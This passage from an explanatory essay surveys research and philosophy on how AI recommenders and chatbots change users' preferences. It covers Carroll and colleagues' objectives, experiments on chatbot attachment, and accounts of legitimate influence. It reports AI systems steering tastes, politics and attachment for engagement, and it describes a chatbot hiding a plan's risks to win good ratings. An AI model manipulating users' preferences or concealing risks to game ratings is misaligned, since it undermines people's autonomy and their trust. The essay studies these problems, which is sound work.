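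The simulation was also simpler than real platforms in important ways. The recommenders chose among only six kinds of slate, and users had to pick something at every step, so a dissatisfied user could not leave. Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on many more beliefs, including beliefs about the world, and say that learning how those preferences change might require far more, and more varied, data.

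### What a random feed has to do with a natural life

Nobody's preferences develop through random exposure, since people choose friends, follow up on questions and walk out of films. A random feed stands in for an ideal in which users control what they see, but it only takes that control away from the recommender without giving it to the user. What a random feed shows also depends on the catalog. The simulation spread content evenly around the circle, but a random sample from a real video platform would contain whatever people upload, including videos they made to get recommended by earlier algorithms.

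In 2024, Carroll and colleagues listed several other baselines that researchers have used to study social media: a feed in reverse chronological order, a different recommender, and no platform at all. Evaluations of the same system could differ depending on the baseline. A person might develop quite differently by spending evenings with neighbors than by scrolling through random videos.

The same paper argues that even a perfect natural baseline would have problems. Using one means giving up on helping people improve their preferences beyond where they would have gone unaided. If a student would have stayed indifferent to mathematics, a tutor that gets her to love it earns nothing extra, because the lessons are scored by the preferences she would have had without the tutor. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build educational assistants and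 therapy chatbots.

The baseline can also reward harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he keeps the ambition and never acts on it. If an assistant motivates him to become a poet, he will come to hate the life. His natural preferences favor poetry at every step, so a system that serves them will push him into it and keep him there. The penalty fails because it evaluates his life as a poet using the preferences he would have had if he had never lived it.

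### Measuring shifts in real people

Since 2025, several large experiments have measured how AI systems change what real people want. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a chatbot's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to befriend its users. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of weekday conversations, and gave another 1,506 people a single conversation for comparison. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people using the friendlier versions became more attached to them, and their intention to seek AI companionship grew.

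These results are a problem for a method that treats initial preferences as safe. People's first ratings favored the chatbots that later made them more attached, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that such short-term preferences overstate long-term approval. A penalty based on the first session could therefore protect the feature that causes the shift.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to follow 981 people who talked to an AI system for five minutes a day over 28 days (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). People's preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In two shorter experiments, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to share an emotional experience with a human or an AI system, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Talking to the AI system made people more willing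 to choose AI the next time, even if they had first asked for a human. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may be learning how supportive AI can be, which would make this a preference update rather than a preference change.

For recommenders, the chronological feed in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X is the closest thing to a natural baseline in a real experiment. Relative to that baseline, the algorithmic feed shifted political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on a combined index. But the baseline was free of the algorithm's influence only for people who had not been using the algorithm, since the others still followed accounts it had led them to. Carroll's networks for reconstructing initial preferences address this kind of problem, but so far only for simulated users.

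None of these studies predicted a shift before it happened or trained a system to avoid one. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a preference-shift penalty on real users. Some researchers have made the simulated users more lifelike instead. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played 50 users of a film recommender that offered only action and horror. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, the simulated users tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. Repeated exposure is known to have a similar effect on people, but the researchers say the result needs further validation.

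Researchers may not need a platform's cooperation to run a test on people. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without help from X, and other researchers have used a browser extension to reorder users' feeds on X. An extension could give some users a penalized ranking and others an ordinary one, and researchers could then survey both groups to check whether their preferences differed as predicted. Training the predictive network would be harder, because it needs long records of what many people saw and chose, and platforms hold most of those records.

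## Which preferences should count, and which changes are acceptable

Even a perfect forecast of how an AI system will change someone's preferences cannot show whether the change is acceptable. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a new field, Preference Science, to study that question and the psychology behind such changes. They wanted psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and others to run experiments and simulations that mainly measure preferences themselves, not just behavior.

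They define a preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something. This covers habits, emotional reactions and goals as well as considered choices, so it is much broader than Russell's ranking of whole possible futures. Someone who opens an app out of habit has a preference for it in this sense, even if she wishes she didn't. The broad definition lets researchers catch effects that a survey of people's considered opinions would miss. But it also makes preference change extremely common, and most of it harmless, so researchers need a way to pick out the changes that matter.

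Franklin and colleagues also sketch how a person's behavior, capability (her physical and mental skills), and choice architecture (the setting in which she chooses) change her preferences. Suppose a news app puts short clips at the top of the screen, so readers watch more of them. They get less practice at reading long articles, find them harder, and come to like them less. They then choose clips even when the app gives both equal prominence. The framework shows the direction of these influences but not their strength, so it can't predict how much the clips would change anyone's taste.

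If behavior creates preferences, a technique that changes what people do today may also change what they want next year. This weakens the common defense that behavioral techniques only influence what people do and leave all the options open.

### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues argue that any ethics of preference change has to account for two further kinds of preference. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have. For example, some people have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. Someone might be happy to become religious through years of study but object to being converted by subliminal messages, even if she ended up with the same faith.

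They think a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also think that appealing to what a person would want after calm, fully informed reflection does not avoid relying on meta-preferences. Choosing that standard is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, using existing guidance on influencing behavior. Colburn argues that hidden influence undermines a person's autonomy because she can't correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. This account rules out subliminal messages and induced addiction, but allows learning and deliberately working on one's own character. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity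 for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler objects to "sludge", such as needless friction that serves the company and not the customer. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to want processes that are not manipulative, serve their interests and help them toward their goals.

These criteria can conflict, so they don't provide a test for sorting real cases. A phone that turns its screen gray at midnight might lead its owner to sleep earlier and eventually to like early nights. That change serves her interests, but it happens without her reflecting on it. We also can't judge an influence by whether it helps with someone's goals when the goals themselves change, as they do for many new parents. Franklin and colleagues leave it to society to develop legal and ethical frameworks that separate acceptable practices from abusive ones.

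### Learning which processes people accept

On page 243 of *Human Compatible*, Russell suggests that machines learn which preference changes are acceptable from people's "meta-preferences", by which he means their preferences about processes of change. Franklin and colleagues call these preference-change preferences. Russell concentrates on processes because he thinks that wanting a particular preference often amounts to having it already. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it, but she lacks the ability to act on that preference.

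He is most comfortable with processes he calls preference-neutral, which a person does not expect to move her preferences in any particular direction. His examples are traveling among many cultures, joining an intellectual community that explores a wide range of moral traditions, and spending time alone to think about life. He compares this to running an experiment, where the person can't know the result beforehand but expects to be better off for it. Neutrality alone is not enough, since a blow to the head could also change someone's preferences in an unpredictable direction, and few people would expect the new ones to be better.

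Russell admits that some people will strongly disagree that his examples are neutral. A devout parent may expect, with some reason, that travel and debate will weaken a child's faith. Neutrality also depends on who is making the prediction. A machine that was good at forecasting preference shifts might predict which itinerary would make Harriet more religious and which less, even though the trip looked entirely open-ended to her. It could then steer her through a process she regards as neutral. If a process must also be neutral given the machine's predictions, then as machines get better at predicting people, fewer processes will qualify.

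Russell also has doubts about nudges, which change how people encounter a choice without removing any options. An employer might use one to get staff to save more for retirement. Russell points out that if the new behavior continues after the employer removes the nudge, something in the person has changed. He thinks it is probably a mix of her preferences and the mental processes that turn preferences into behavior. Nudges also rest on a particular idea of a better life, which he thinks conflicts with letting people have their own preferences. He would rather build aids that show people the long-term consequences of their decisions and teach them to recognize those consequences early.

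### When the higher preferences change too

Russell's remedy would work best if people's views about acceptable change stayed fixed while their other preferences changed. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve describes a woman who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant and then comes to prefer steak. If all she ever wants from a meal is pleasure, her change of taste causes no difficulty, because whichever dinner gives her more pleasure is better for her.

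But people also care about which preferences they have, and this can change as well. Voorhoeve uses "extended preferences" to mean a person's ranking of possible lives, each of which combines a situation with a set of preferences to have in it. He scores each life from 0, for the one the person considers worst, to 1, for the one she considers best. A score of 0.8 means she would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst.

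In his example, Paul has an artist's preferences, and gives 0.8 to his life as a struggling artist and 0.3 to life as a successful banker with a banker's preferences. If he became that banker, he would give the banker's life 1. Scoring each life by the preferences Paul would have in it makes the change an improvement, from 0.8 to 1, but ignores his present wish to remain someone who cares about art. Scoring both lives by his present preferences makes the change a loss, from 0.8 to 0.3, and would still treat him as badly off once he was a contented banker. Averaging his preferences, weighted by how long he holds them, has both faults. If Paul had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, the average would count evening classes in art appreciation as good for him, even though as a banker he sees no value in them.

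Voorhoeve's argument concerns which preferences to have, but people's views about acceptable ways of changing preferences can change in the same way. Someone who joins a sect may come to approve of its methods of persuasion, and someone who gets used to a flattering assistant may stop objecting to flattery. An AI system that updates its record of these views would then treat its own influence as acceptable, while one that keeps the original record would hold people to standards they may have had good reasons to abandon.

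The best reply is to discount some views because of how people came to hold them. Voorhoeve accepts that coercion, oppression or the subversion of someone's reasoning might discredit the views that person holds afterward. If a machine followed this rule, people's permission to manipulate them would not count if the machine had obtained it through manipulation. However, the rule comes from outside the preferences the machine is learning, so someone has to choose it. It also doesn't help with Paul, because Voorhoeve assumes that he was not coerced or oppressed and that his reasoning was not subverted.

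For cases like Paul's, Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with very different values recognize, such as health, leisure, close relationships and the means to develop the preferences one wants. A machine could protect these goods without deciding whether art is better than banking. But this approach would depart somewhat from Russell's position, since he writes that AI researchers should not decide what people's preferences ought to be (p. 220).

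### Four objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives in their 2024 paper, including the real-time, final and myopic rewards and the natural-shift baseline, and none of them lets engineers avoid these questions. Each one either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious to be useful. In another of their examples, Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

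An assistant that serves Alice's initial preferences will refuse. As with Bob, the risk is reward lock-in. For example, if a man starts using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage patterns he would otherwise have come to question. Serving initial preferences can also push people into lives they hate. Derek's initial preferences favor poetry, just as his natural ones do, so serving them would also make him a poet. As a poet, he rates each step −10, for a total of −1,000 after 100 steps, while every step counts as a success under the system's objective. Learning preferences again might help Derek, who would ask to stop, but it would not help Bob, who would ask for more conspiracy theories.

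Another approach is to treat one set of preferences as correct and serve it throughout, such as what the person would want if she were free of cognitive biases. The choice is hard to justify, and the numbers in the model may not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story can fit the same numbers and make the influence look desirable. Bob's numbers could equally describe a man who hates exercise, comes to love it once someone gets him started, and loses interest whenever he stops. Most people would want the system to leave the original Bob alone, but many would want it to help this other man. Even a well-chosen set of preferences can have odd results, since if engineers privilege Derek's ambition, the system will turn him into someone who no longer has it.

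Engineers could instead forbid the system from influencing people's preferences at all. It would have to satisfy those preferences as well as it could while leaving them to develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

Their own proposal permits some influence. A policy is acceptable if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. The system then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student who is indifferent to mathematics scores a course of lessons at 1 and no lessons at 0, but would score them at 10 and 0 if she came to love mathematics. She favors the lessons either way, so the tutor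 may teach her even though this will change her, which a ban on influence would not allow.

For Bob, however, the proposal has the same result as a ban. Under his original preferences, any conspiracy content is worse than doing nothing, so only doing nothing is acceptable. The requirement is also strict because it covers every state of mind that *any* policy could produce. If a bad tutor could make the student hate mathematics, the version of her who hates it could veto the good tutor's lessons.

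Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either allow only unambiguously good influence, and risk building systems that do very little, or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable, and risk getting them wrong. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to assist someone whose preferences change. This is good evidence that acceptable help doesn't require a perfect objective, but weaker evidence that AI systems will provide such help. A friend who gives bad advice affects a few people and usually sees the results, while one AI system may advise millions. Carroll and colleagues also worry that commercial pressures will often conflict with users' well-being.

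### Judging how a change came about

The reward functions in this model score what happens, but they cannot directly score how one set of preferences replaces another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, starts from the fact that people keep meeting situations they never imagined and have to form new values in response. A machine can therefore do harm by preventing change as well as by causing it. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann concludes that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, illustrate the danger of preventing change with a mathematical model of a population. In the model, assistants that pull users strongly toward their past values slow the users'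 adaptation to changing social conditions.

On Ammann's preliminary account, a change in someone's preferences is more legitimate the more they direct it themselves and the more able they are to slow, stop or redirect it. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and listens for weeks until he loves it is in charge throughout, unlike a woman whose cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love it. Ammann finds it much harder to judge the case of someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender system kept playing videos about it. Nobody forced this person, but they didn't set out to change either, and the platform's commercial interests helped decide what they saw. Of the three cases, this one most resembles what existing AI systems do.

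Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, make governing how preferences form the central aim of alignment, in place of satisfying whatever preferences people have. They think influence is natural and unavoidable, and they criticize the unanimity rule because doing nothing always passes it. In their scheme, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints:

- It should not create lasting conflict between her short-term wants and her longer-term goals and values.
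- Looking back at the end of some period, she should endorse the course her life took.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly, compared with a chosen baseline.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that her preferences depend on.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it should favor keeping her options open.

They call these constraints meta-preferences, although designers would impose them and the person need not hold them.

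If the conspiracy theories are false, the constraint on factual errors rules out converting Bob, whatever he says afterward. It doesn't rule out Paul's move into banking, which need not involve any false belief. Asking people to endorse the result has the same weakness as a final rating, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Protection would have to come from the limit on how far and how fast preferences may move. Kanwal and Tran leave open the limit, the way of measuring distance and the baseline, so whoever chooses these settings will be deciding which changes are acceptable. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor, and they warn that leaving people alone is a poor standard for someone already headed for addiction or violence.

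### What OpenAI asks of its models

AI companies already have to give their models some instructions about this. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced that the company had reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also explains how models should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

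This aim gives clear guidance when a chatbot hides a plan's risks from a user to get a good rating, because hiding them weakens her ability to understand her choice. It gives less guidance when each option respects a choice the person has made. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes many of the new examples because their answers are overdetermined and so do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Alice's fast-food order is a difficult case because refusing it respects the decision she made in advance, while placing it respects the one she is making now.
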